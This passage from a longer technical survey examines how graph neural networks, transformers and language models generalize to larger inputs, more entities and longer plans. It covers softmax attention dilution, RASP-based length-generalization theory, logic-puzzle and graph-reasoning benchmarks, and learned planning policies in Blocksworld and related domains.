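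Laber and colleagues found that a node's value grows with its degree for gene regulation, population growth and brain activity. In their population model, a node settles where

0.5x² = Σⱼ √xⱼ.

If all of a node's k neighbours have the value 4, this gives x = 2√k. A node in a graph of 64 nodes has at most 63 neighbours, so its value is at most about 16. With 800 neighbours, the value is about 57, and f and g receive inputs far outside their training range. In the epidemic model, x is the probability of being infected, so it cannot exceed 1 however many neighbours a node has.

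This confirms the cause suggested by the example of smoking friends, except that a large sum over neighbours causes errors here only when it pushes the node's own value out of range. The sum also becomes very large for an epidemic, but the model multiplies it by g(xᵢ) exactly as the true system does, and no learned function takes it as input. The explanation is incomplete, because the errors for the chemical reaction rose on the most uneven graphs even though its values do not grow with degree.

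The models still settled into stable states on large graphs with uneven degrees, but those states could differ from the true ones. Checking only whether the predictions stabilized would therefore not reveal the error.

### Separating size from density

Some tests change several things at once. In *Going with the Flow*, Kempinski and Kachman (2025) trained graph neural networks to estimate the Banzhaf value of each agent in a flow network whose links the agents control. This value is the average amount by which the maximum flow rises when an agent joins a group of others. Computing it exactly requires considering every possible group, which becomes infeasible beyond about 20 agents.

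Kempinski and Kachman report strong generalization to networks with different properties from those in training. One of their comparisons goes from 50 nodes, 10 agents and a link probability of 0.5 to 100 nodes, 20 agents and a link probability of 0.7. This raises the average number of outgoing links per node from about 25 to 69, and a change in accuracy could come from the number of nodes, the number of agents or the link density. Kempinski and Kachman also scale the values to add up to 1, so doubling the number of agents halves the average value. The same relative error is then half as large in absolute terms, which is why they focus on relative performance.

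Wittig and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same graph neural network on graphs with a constant average degree and on graphs with a constant link probability. Leskovec and colleagues found that many real graphs fall between these two cases, with an average degree that rises with size but more slowly than the number of nodes. A graph neural network that passes the constant-degree test may therefore still be applied to unfamiliar neighbourhoods as a real graph grows. The test with constant link probability exaggerates how much the neighbourhoods change.

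## Language models on longer and recombined problems

A graph neural network receives facts as nodes and links, but a language model receives them as text, so adding entities usually makes its input longer. The increase depends on how the number of stated facts grows. Suppose a prompt states whether each pair of people are friends, using one sentence of about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per pair. Ten people need 45 sentences, or about 450 tokens, while 100 people need 4,950 sentences, or about 50,000 tokens. If the prompt lists only actual friendships and each person has five friends, 100 people need only 250 sentences.

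Text can also grow while the number of entities stays the same, as in a long story about Anna, Bob and Carol, which requires length generalization but not size generalization. Compositional generalization can be required without more text or more entities. For example, a model that saw "Anna's brother" and "Bob's mother" in training may have to interpret "Anna's mother". In practice, problems with more entities tend to require all three kinds of generalization, because they contain longer chains of relations, such as "a friend of a friend of a friend of Anna's". If accuracy falls as a problem grows, we can't tell which kind of generalization failed unless the test separately varies the length of the text, the number of entities and whether the combinations are new.

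### An exact match, but only for beginnings

Language models have one exact property that resembles projectivity. They produce text from left to right, and the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

To find the probability of the first m tokens, we sum the probability of the whole text over every possible ending. The probabilities of the last token sum to 1 whatever comes before it, so its factor disappears. The factor before it then disappears for the same reason, and so on until only the factors for the first m tokens remain. The first m tokens therefore have the same probability however much text follows.

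The property does not extend to other subsets. Suppose a left-to-right model lists people and whether they smoke. The first person smokes with probability 1/2, and each later person's smoking habit matches the previous person's with probability 0.9. If the list is Anna, Bob, Carol, then Anna and Bob match with probability 0.9, and removing Carol doesn't change this. Anna and Carol match if Bob matches both of them or neither, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If we remove Bob from the list, Anna and Carol match with probability 0.9.

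An exchangeable model assigns the same probabilities whatever order people are listed in. If its distribution over the first m people did not change as more people were added, the same would hold for any m people, and the model would be projective. A language model's design does not guarantee exchangeability, and the order of a list can affect its answers.

Consistency over beginnings also doesn't guarantee that answers stay the same when we add entities, because a question usually comes after the facts. If we add Carol to a prompt about Anna and Bob, the new text comes before the question, so the model may change its answer about Anna and Bob.

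### What goes wrong as the input grows

Most language models are transformers. In each layer, attention updates the internal state of every token with a weighted average of other tokens' states. The model must also represent the order of the tokens, most simply by learning a separate list of numbers for each position. If no training text has more than 100 tokens, the list for position 101 keeps its random starting values, and the model's behaviour there is arbitrary.

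Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, describe a remedy that shifts the positions of each training text by a random amount, so that texts of 100 tokens can occupy positions up to 200. They suggest doing the same with numbered names, so that a model can train on "ball 150" without seeing 150 balls together. This removes one cause of failure, but transformers trained with shifted positions still fail on many longer inputs.

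Another cause is that attention weights must add up to 1. If the items have scores e₁, …, eₙ, item k receives the weight

exp(eₖ/θ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ/θ),

where θ is a constant called the temperature. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that no weight can exceed exp(δ/θ)/n, where δ is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, δ has a fixed maximum, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the input grows.

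How soon this matters depends on δ. On a text of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.69 across the attention heads of Google's Gemma 2B, each of which computes one such weighted average. With θ = 1, an item that outscores every other item by 5.69 gets a weight of 0.95 among 16 items but only 0.07 among 4,096. The largest δ was 14.78, and a head with that δ could still give one item half the weight among 2.6 million.

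One remedy is to lower the temperature as the input grows. This resembles weight scaling in reverse, since the scores must count for more in larger worlds. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports that, in a task with tables of cards, the best temperature for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and the best one for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. Lowering the temperature as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs increased worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

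Sharpening a network's attention does not help if its attention scores are slightly wrong. Veličković and colleagues trained a network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, and its attention spread out on larger sets. *Attention at Absolute Zero* repeats the task and sets the temperature to zero, so the item with the highest score gets all the attention. The networks were still right on only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their scores contained small errors that depended on an item's class. In sets of 16, the top two items are rarely close enough for these errors to matter, so training never removed them. In sets of thousands, neighbouring values differ by less than the errors.

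Models must also keep track of which fact belongs to which entity. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie" and asked what one of the people loves. They also ran each model on a rearranged list and copied part of its internal state from that run into the original run. The model should now name what the second person loves if the copied state encodes "second in the list", or what Ann loves if it encodes "Ann".

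Earlier studies with two or three entities found strong evidence that models look up the answer by position. In lists of 20 entities, this held only near the beginning and the end. In the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of a small Gemma model, which relied more on the name itself or on a direct pointer to the answer.

### Shortcuts that training does not rule out

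As with the traffic rules, several procedures may fit every small example. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count from one number to another. When the training sequences included every length up to 50, the models counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 100. When all the training sequences had the same length, the models did not generalize at all. A model could fit those sequences by stopping after a fixed number of steps, without checking whether it had reached the final number.

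Addition has a less obvious shortcut. A column passes on a carry only if its two digits add up to 9, which random digits do with probability 0.1. The probability that five given columns in a row all do so is 1 in 100,000, so a model trained on random numbers can do well by looking just a few digits to the right. When Zhou and colleagues added markers that help the model match up digits, it generalized to longer random sums. It failed on sums where the carry runs through every column, such as 381 + 619, if the carry ran further than any in training. Training on carries of all lengths in equal proportions solved this. More random sums would have included hardly any long carries.

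A network may also learn a correct procedure and a shortcut together. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) reports this in transformers trained to decide whether two nodes of a graph are connected. A transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ steps. A two-layer transformer was right on more than 99% of pairs fewer than nine steps apart, but unreliable on pairs more than nine steps apart. Seven layers would be enough to recognize that the ends of a 1,024-node path are connected, compared with 1,023 layers for a graph neural network. But the number of layers needed still depends on the graph.

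### Nearly right about every pair

A model without any of these problems still makes occasional mistakes, and a larger world gives it more opportunities to make them. Suppose it judges whether two entities are related with 99.9% accuracy, and we need every pair to be right. If errors are independent,

P(all pairs right) = 0.999^(n(n−1)/2).

This is 0.96 for 10 entities, which form 45 pairs, and 0.007 for 100 entities, which form 4,950.

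*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) defines a model's horizon length as the number of steps after which its chance of having made no mistake drops below a threshold, usually 50%. In this example, the horizon length is 693 pairs, enough for a group of 37. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon ten times as long but raises the group size only to 118, because the number of pairs grows roughly as n².

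The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that the model misreads each entity's description with probability 0.0005 and judges a pair correctly whenever it has read both descriptions correctly. Accuracy per pair is still 99.9%, but for 100 entities the probability that all pairs are right is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 0.95. One misreading can cause errors in all 99 pairs that include that entity, so the errors are concentrated in fewer worlds. In general, if accuracy per pair is 99.9%, the probability that all 4,950 pairs are right can be anywhere from 0 to 0.999. For 45 pairs, the range is only from 0.955 to 0.999, so a test on ten entities would hardly show whether errors are independent.

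The formula also assumes that accuracy per pair stays the same as the number of entities grows. If attention spreads out and the error rate doubles to 0.2% among 100 entities, the probability of judging every pair correctly falls from 0.007 to 0.00005. But a model that checks its work may correct some errors, and many questions don't require every pair. To establish that Anna and Dan are linked through three friendships, a model needs only three correct judgements, and at the original error rate the probability of getting all three right is 0.997.

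### Which tasks should carry over

Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to predict on which tasks transformers will generalize to longer inputs. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can compute. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

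"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The conjecture also requires training data varied enough that no shorter program fits the data but fails on longer inputs.

To copy "a c d b", a model can look in the original for the symbol it has just written, then write the one that follows. This works for a list of any length if no symbol occurs twice. In "a b a a b", an "a" could be followed by either symbol, so the model has to work out its exact position, which RASP-L does not allow. In the tests, models trained on sequences of up to 40 different symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly, while models trained with only two symbols, which had to repeat, failed on longer sequences. Sorting and finding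 the most frequent symbol also generalized. On addition without markers and on parity (deciding whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd), accuracy was no better than chance for inputs five or more tokens longer than any in training.

Parity became learnable when the model wrote down the running result after each 1, which splits one long calculation into single steps. Most models trained on lengths above 35 were then perfectly accurate at length 50. But writing out intermediate results lowered accuracy on finding the most frequent symbol, where those results were hard to compute with a short program.

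The conjecture describes a pattern but does not explain how training finds the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not make a task easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights probably mixes many computations chaotically until one proves useful.

### Guarantees without a known size

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each n, the learner chooses a nearly simplest transformer among those that are right on every input of length up to n/2. The theorem covers tasks that can be solved in C-RASP, a language whose programs count earlier positions with some property, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. For each such task there is a length N₀ such that, for every n above N₀,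 any transformer the learner chooses is right on all inputs of length up to n.

The proof relies on the preference for simplicity, which leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from. Each wrong procedure makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner then discards it, so eventually only correct ones remain.

Copying a sequence meets the theorem's condition if no symbol repeats, but not if the sequence is arbitrary. A transformer of the required form needs only about log N bits of information about the first half of a 2N-symbol input to compute its outputs on the second half. Copying an arbitrary sequence of N binary symbols would require N bits.

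Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. The transformers could copy the longer sequences only when no symbol was repeated. The researchers also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of sequences that a machine with fixed, finite memory can recognize. The transformers generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found programs and failed on the four for which they had proved that none exists. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether such a program exists for any given regular language, and its experiments agree with the predictions.

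The theorem does not specify how large N₀ is, a weakness it shares with many results about limits in relational models. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no computable formula gives a training length N₀ that is always sufficient, even for programs of depth two and even when an upper bound on the size of the correct program is known. If the transformer calculates with a fixed number of digits, a length exponential in the size of the program is sufficient, and some tasks require examples that long. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that the original theory also gives no bound on the number of training examples.

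### New names for new entities

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols, so it cannot describe a world in which new entities have new names. Sarrof and colleagues therefore extended it to C*-RASP. C*-RASP programs can check whether two places in the text mention the same entity, but cannot refer to any particular entity by name. This check serves the same purpose as a variable in a relational rule. They proved a similar guarantee for inputs that grow in both length and number of entities.

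One example concerns a bag and a log of actions that add or remove colours. If the log can add a colour only when it is absent and remove it only when it is present, counting is enough, whatever the length of the log or the number of colours. Red is in the bag at the end if the number of times it was added, plus one if it was there at the start, exceeds the number of times it was removed. Counting fails if the log may contain redundant actions. After "add red, add red, remove red", additions outnumber removals, but the bag contains no red. The model has to find the last action that affected red, which C*-RASP cannot do in general.

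Sarrof and colleagues trained small transformers on logs of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them separately on more colours and on longer logs. Accuracy stayed high in both tests when the logs had no redundant actions, but declined in both when they did. The form of the rule was therefore the obstacle in both tests.

### Early tests of recombination

Researchers measured these failures before they had a theory of them. In the SCAN task, which Lake and Baroni introduced in 2018, a network translates commands such as "jump twice and walk" into sequences of actions. Accuracy was above 99% on a random sample of commands. When networks were trained only on commands requiring up to 22 actions and tested on commands requiring 24 to 48, the best one was about 21% accurate.

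COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020) tests models on new combinations in English sentences, such as a noun used as an object after appearing only as a subject in training. Accuracy was 96–99% on familiar combinations and 16–35% on new ones. CLUTRR (Sinha et al., 2019) is the test closest to relational rules. Each problem gives a short story about a family, and the model must work out how two members are related. For example, if Anna is Bob's mother and Bob is Carol's father, then Anna is Carol's grandmother. Models trained on short chains of such facts were less accurate on longer chains of up to ten facts. A graph neural network that received the family as a graph generalized better than models that received the story as text.

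Those networks were small and learned only the task at hand. In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested large language models and found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. They argued that errors compound as the number of steps grows. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, they also suggested that transformers match patterns by analogy and so cannot learn systematic procedures. The successes on counting and sorting are evidence against such a general limit.

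### Logic puzzles with more houses

Nobody outside the companies that train large language models knows exactly what problem sizes the training data contain. Tests of these models can show how accuracy changes with problem size, but usually not whether a problem is larger than any in the training data.

*ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 puzzles in which clues such as "the person who likes milk is Eric" determine who lives in which house and what each person drinks or does. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements. The puzzles range from two houses with two attributes (four arrangements) to six houses with six attributes (about 10¹⁷). A model gets credit for a puzzle only if it gets every attribute of every house right.

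| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10³ | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 10¹⁰ or more | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Repeated attempts were a poor substitute for this reasoning on the largest puzzles. When Lin and colleagues let GPT-4o try each puzzle 128 times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right, its score rose from 19.6% to 92.9% on medium puzzles but only from 0.5% to 7% on the largest. An early version of o1 wrote more steps for harder puzzles until the number levelled off.

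These groups do not isolate the number of entities. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 1,296 possible arrangements. Increasing the houses to six raises that to about 270 billion, while increasing the attributes to six raises it only to 46,656. Larger puzzles therefore tend to have more houses, but they also have more attributes and clues.

Errors in different cells are also far from independent. Overall, o1 solved 81.0% of the puzzles but filled in only 78.7% of the cells correctly. If errors were independent, even its 42.5% success rate on the largest puzzles, which average about 29 cells, would imply that about 97% of their cells were right. When o1 failed, it must have got much of the grid wrong or left it out. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) gives examples from another model of how this can happen, such as an answer with no usable grid or one in which every row lacks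 a column. That model failed on 21.7% of large puzzles and 79.6% of the largest.

### Small language models reading larger graphs

When researchers train models themselves, they know the training sizes. In *Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference*, Podstawski (2026) further trained three language models with three to four billion parameters on 1,200 graphs of 20 to 30 nodes, written out as text. The models had to estimate twelve properties, such as the average degree, the number of triangles and the diameter. The table shows how well they ranked graphs of similar size by these properties, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

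| Nodes | Llama 3.2 | Phi-4-mini | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 (training sizes) | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| 60–70 | 0.806 | 0.918 | 0.865 |
| 100–110 | 0.841 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| 140–150 | 0.755 | 0.749 | 0.847 |

The decline was sometimes uneven. Llama's correlation fell to 0.573 for graphs of 130 to 140 nodes before partly recovering, so a test at a single larger size could mislead.

A model can rank graphs correctly without estimating their values accurately. If it reported half the true number of triangles for every graph, it would still have a rank correlation of 1. Podstawski gives only rank correlations for the larger graphs and warns that the estimates may deteriorate faster than the rankings. Some properties are also easier to estimate because the text begins with the numbers of nodes and links. Average degree and density can be calculated from those two numbers without reading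 the rest of the graph.

The figures in the table come from texts that list each node's neighbours together. When the texts listed the same links one pair at a time, the correlations for 140 to 150 nodes fell to between 0.60 and 0.66. The layout affected these language models more as the graphs grew, whereas a graph neural network gives the same answer however we list the links.

### One rule and 144 variables

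In *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a single relational rule: if x = y and y = z, then x = z. Each prompt contains equations between randomly chosen pairs of variables and asks whether two variables are equal. The researchers varied the number of variables and the probability that an equation directly links a given pair, and recorded each model's highest error rate for each number of variables.

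With 144 variables, this was above 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning and about 22% for Gemini 3 Flash. It was 3.4% for a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, and about 1% for GPT-5 mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning switched on.

A simple shortcut could produce an error rate above 90% on yes-or-no questions, which is much worse than guessing. The errors peaked near the density at which chains of equations connect almost all the variables. At that density, with 144 variables, only about 3.5% of pairs are directly linked by an equation. A model that answered "yes" only for those pairs would be wrong about 95% of the time. The error rates by distance fit this explanation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on 4.4% of pairs with a direct equation, 58% of pairs two steps apart and about 85% of pairs three steps apart. Stating the rule in the prompt made no noticeable difference, but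 describing the problem as one about connections in a graph helped.

DeepSeek-R1's error rate rose from 0.04% at three steps to 0.78% at seven. If every step had the same independent chance of error, the rate at seven steps would have been only about 0.09%. The rise was steeper than that possibly because nearby variables often have several chains between them, so a model can miss one and still find the answer. With 200 variables, its error rate exceeded 10% at some densities, even when each prompt contained only one question.

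Results on longer proofs also differ greatly between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), accuracy fell with problem size for every model. Gemini 3.1 remained almost perfect on the longer problems, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 did somewhat less well. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, fell below 40% on the longest. The problem size at which one model fails therefore poorly predicts where a later model will fail, even one from the same company.

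## Planning with more objects than in training

In the tests described so far, a model answers a question about a given set of facts. An agent also acts, and each action changes the facts. With more objects, the agent may have more actions to choose from and may need to take more of them to reach its goal.

A planning domain defines the relations that objects can have and the actions that change them. In Blocksworld, the standard example, each block stands on the table or on another block, and an agent can move any block with nothing on top of it. A planning problem adds particular blocks, a starting arrangement and a goal. Classical planning is the search for a series of actions that solves one problem, while generalized planning is the search for a single policy for the whole domain. A policy is a rule that chooses the next action from the current state and the goal. It is correct if following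 it reaches the goal in every problem in the domain, however many objects there are.

### A policy for any number of blocks

Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2024), in *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains*, describe a simple Blocksworld policy that puts all the blocks on the table, then builds the goal towers from the bottom up. With n blocks, the first stage takes at most n − 1 moves, because at least one block is already on the table and each move adds another. These moves are always possible because every tower has a free top block and the table has unlimited room. In the second stage, each move puts one block in its final position, which again takes at most n − 1 moves. The total is at most 2(n − 1), or 98 moves for 50 blocks. The argument works for every n because no move in the second stage has to undo another.

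An agent following the strategy as stated has to remember which stage it has reached, or it might take apart its own half-built towers. It doesn't need this memory if it moves only unsettled blocks. A block is settled if it and all the blocks beneath it are already where the goal requires. However, checking this can require looking at every block beneath it, and towers can be taller when there are more blocks.

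A policy can also solve every small problem and fail on larger ones. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks in one direction towards some loose nuts, collecting spanners that each work only once. Picking up only the first three spanners works for up to three nuts but fails with four. Picking up every spanner works for any number of nuts, as long as there are enough spanners. As with the traffic rules, we can't tell the two policies apart using only small problems.

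### Learning a policy from small problems

*Neural Logic Machines* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2019) was an early success. Its network represents each property of an object, and each relation between objects, as a number between 0 and 1. The same learned functions apply to any number of objects, as in a graph neural network. The network imitates "there exists" by taking a maximum and "for all" by taking a minimum.

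Dong and colleagues trained the network on 2 to 12 blocks, adding blocks only after it passed a test at the current size. With 50 blocks, it succeeded every time and took 84 moves on average. Only four in ten training runs passed the final test at the training sizes, and the perfect score comes from those runs. A memory network without this logical structure solved no problems even with ten blocks. *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026) reports that Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas used a graph neural network in 2020 to learn Blocksworld policies that worked on problems orders of magnitude larger than those in training.

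Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024) trained a graph neural network to estimate how many steps remain between a state and the goal. The policy moves to the unvisited neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. The network passes messages between objects mentioned in the same fact, then combines the messages each object receives using a smooth version of the maximum. After training on four to nine blocks, the policy solved all 17 test problems with a single goal tower of 10 to 17 blocks, and all 22 with several towers and up to 20 blocks. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy was trained with up to 14 balls and solved all 18 problems with 16 to 50 balls.

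### What two variables cannot express

Standard graph neural networks can compute only properties that we can define in first-order logic with two variables and counting, known as C₂. Two variables go further than one might expect, because we can reuse them. "x has a friend who has a friend who smokes" needs only two: once we have moved on to the friend, x is free to stand for someone else. But "x and z have a friend in common" involves three people at once. The same problem arises in Grid, a domain in which a key opens a lock if they have the same shape:

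Opens(k, l) if there is a shape s such that Key(k, s) and Lock(l, s).

As this theory predicts, the networks in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) learned general optimal policies for domains where two variables are enough, but not for those that need three.

Giving every triple of objects its own state would remove the limit, but 50 objects form 125,000 ordered triples. The 2024 network instead gives a state to each of the 2,500 pairs and passes messages within some groups of three pairs, such as (x,y), (y,z) and (x,z). This helped in Logistics, where trucks and an aeroplane deliver packages. After training with two to five cities, the standard network solved 10 of 20 problems with 15 to 19 cities, and the extended one solved all 20.

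The limit may not show up in success rates. In a domain with robot vacuum cleaners, both networks solved all 20 test problems, but the standard one took 215 steps on average and the extended one took nine. The standard network seems to have reached the goal largely by accident.

The limit can also cause failures unrelated to size. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks to find a route through grids of fewer than 30 cells, then tested them on grids of up to 32. The standard network solved 60% of the problems and the extended one 100%. The objects in this task were rows and columns, so a step from one cell to the next involved three of them. If each cell had been an object, two variables would have been enough. Whether a network can learn a policy therefore depends partly on what the modeller treats as an object.

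Edge Transformers, which use attention and can express properties with three variables, solved none of the Logistics problems. Ståhlberg and colleagues suspect this is because attention weights depend on the number of objects. That can't be the whole explanation, because these networks also solved only 4% of the grid problems, which were hardly larger than those in training.

### How large a network must be

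Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023) asked how the necessary size of a network grows with the number of objects in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* They measured size by depth (the number of layers) and breadth (the largest number of objects the network processes together).

Their analysis works backwards from the goal. Suppose we want to clear block B, and A is on top of it. We first have to clear A, then empty the robot's hand, and then lift A. While emptying the hand, we must not put anything on A, so there is one condition to protect. The largest number of conditions that we have to protect at the same time is the width k. If we can achieve the conditions one after another without losing optimality, a network can solve the problem with

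breadth (k + 1) · β and depth proportional to T,

where β is the largest number of places in any relation and T is the length of the shortest plan. For a single goal such as clearing one block, the width is 1 in Blocksworld and 0 in Logistics, regardless of the number of objects. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, no constant breadth is known to be enough. A network of fixed size probably can't solve Sokoban in general.

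A planning problem with constant breadth may still need a deeper network as the number of objects grows. Mao and colleagues trained networks on a simplified Logistics domain with fewer than ten cities. A network with three layers solved all problems with 10 cities, but only 30% with 30 cities and 23% with 50 cities. A network with n/5 + 1 layers, where n is the number of cities, solved them all. Both networks have three layers at 10 cities, so a test at that size would not have distinguished them.

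A three-layer network always succeeded at clearing one block, because moving free blocks to the table at random works eventually. But with 50 blocks it needed 15.7 moves on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew with the number of blocks. A shallow network can't identify which tower contains the block if the block is too far down.

These theorems show what size is sufficient, not what is necessary, and they don't guarantee that training finds the right policy.

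### From 20 blocks to 488

Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies*, tested graph-network policies on the much larger problems of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The ten domains, which include these eight, had 90 test problems each.

| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in tests | Problems solved |
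|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 488 | 90 |
| Spanner | 22 | 833 | 90 |
| Satellite | 32 | 402 | 88 |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 80 |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 67 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 1,327 | 64 |
| Sokoban | 128 | 9,884 | 13 |
| Floortile | 40 | 1,022 | 0 |

Across all ten domains, the policies solved 668 of 900 problems. LAMA, a strong classical planner that searches for a new plan for each problem, solved 586. The policies' total is slightly high because Aichmüller and colleagues tested five saved networks per domain and reported the best result.

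Before each decision, a short search explores states several actions ahead, and the network chooses which one to aim for. The search keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. With 488 blocks there are about 238,000 possible facts of the form "A is on B", so the search can become very slow. Aichmüller and colleagues replaced each such fact with two simpler ones, "A is on some block" and "some block is on B", which leaves 976 possible facts. They kept the full fact if it was part of the goal. This raised the number of problems solved from 5 to 30 among the 30 hardest in Blocksworld.

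Some of the failures have causes other than size. In Floortile, where a robot paints tiles and can get stuck behind them, the policies failed even on the easy problems. Aichmüller and colleagues attribute this to a weak training signal, since the network rarely learned from failed attempts how to avoid dead ends. In Sokoban, the policies solved 13 of the 30 easy problems and none of the others, as one might expect from Mao and colleagues' analysis.

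### The puzzle dispute

Language models can plan by writing out a list of moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested this on four puzzles with a growing number of objects. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld.

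Shojaee and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell to almost zero accuracy above a certain problem size. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

However, adding disks makes the solution much longer. To move the largest disk, we first have to move the n − 1 others out of the way, and afterwards we have to move them back on top. The number of moves therefore doubles with each extra disk, plus one, which gives

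2ⁿ − 1,

or 31 moves for five disks and 1,023 for ten. Errors compound over these moves, as they do over pairs of entities. With independent errors and 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the puzzle with probability 0.97 for five disks, 0.36 for ten and 0.02 for twelve, which looks like a collapse when we plot accuracy against the number of disks.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, raised further objections. At about ten tokens per move, 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Some models stopped early and wrote that this was to avoid a long answer. River Crossing with six or more pairs has no solution if the boat holds three people, as it did in these tests, so even a correct answer that no solution exists would have scored zero. In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several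 models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. This shows that the models could write the well-known procedure as code, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi problems with more than 12 disks and River Crossing problems with six or more pairs. The remaining failures are harder to dismiss, because accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks, where the answer takes only about 2,600 tokens. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

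A constant error rate doesn't explain the Hanoi results either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If errors were equally likely at every move, a model with that record would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. Errors must have become more frequent as the number of disks or the length of the answer increased.

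Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models an algorithm didn't help, which they took as evidence that the models could not reliably follow steps. This is a fair test for Hanoi, where the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the number of disks from the length of the answer. The puzzle always has ten disks, and only the number of moves the model must write varies. The disks have random labels so that the model can't rely on a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in a pattern that fits an accumulation of small random errors. Length alone can therefore cause a collapse, though this test can't show whether extra disks make it worse.

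Newer models can handle far larger problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched LAMA on standard benchmarks. They produced valid plans for Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and their longest valid plans had 1,194 steps. In Shojaee and colleagues' version of Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 had failed by the time problems reached 30 blocks. The figures for the newer models are their largest successes, so they don't measure how often the models succeed at those sizes.

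Performance also varies between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of planning problems without help, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than as part of a system built around a formal planning language. That system solved every problem in three of the four sets.

### Varying one thing at a time

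The number of objects affects each puzzle differently.

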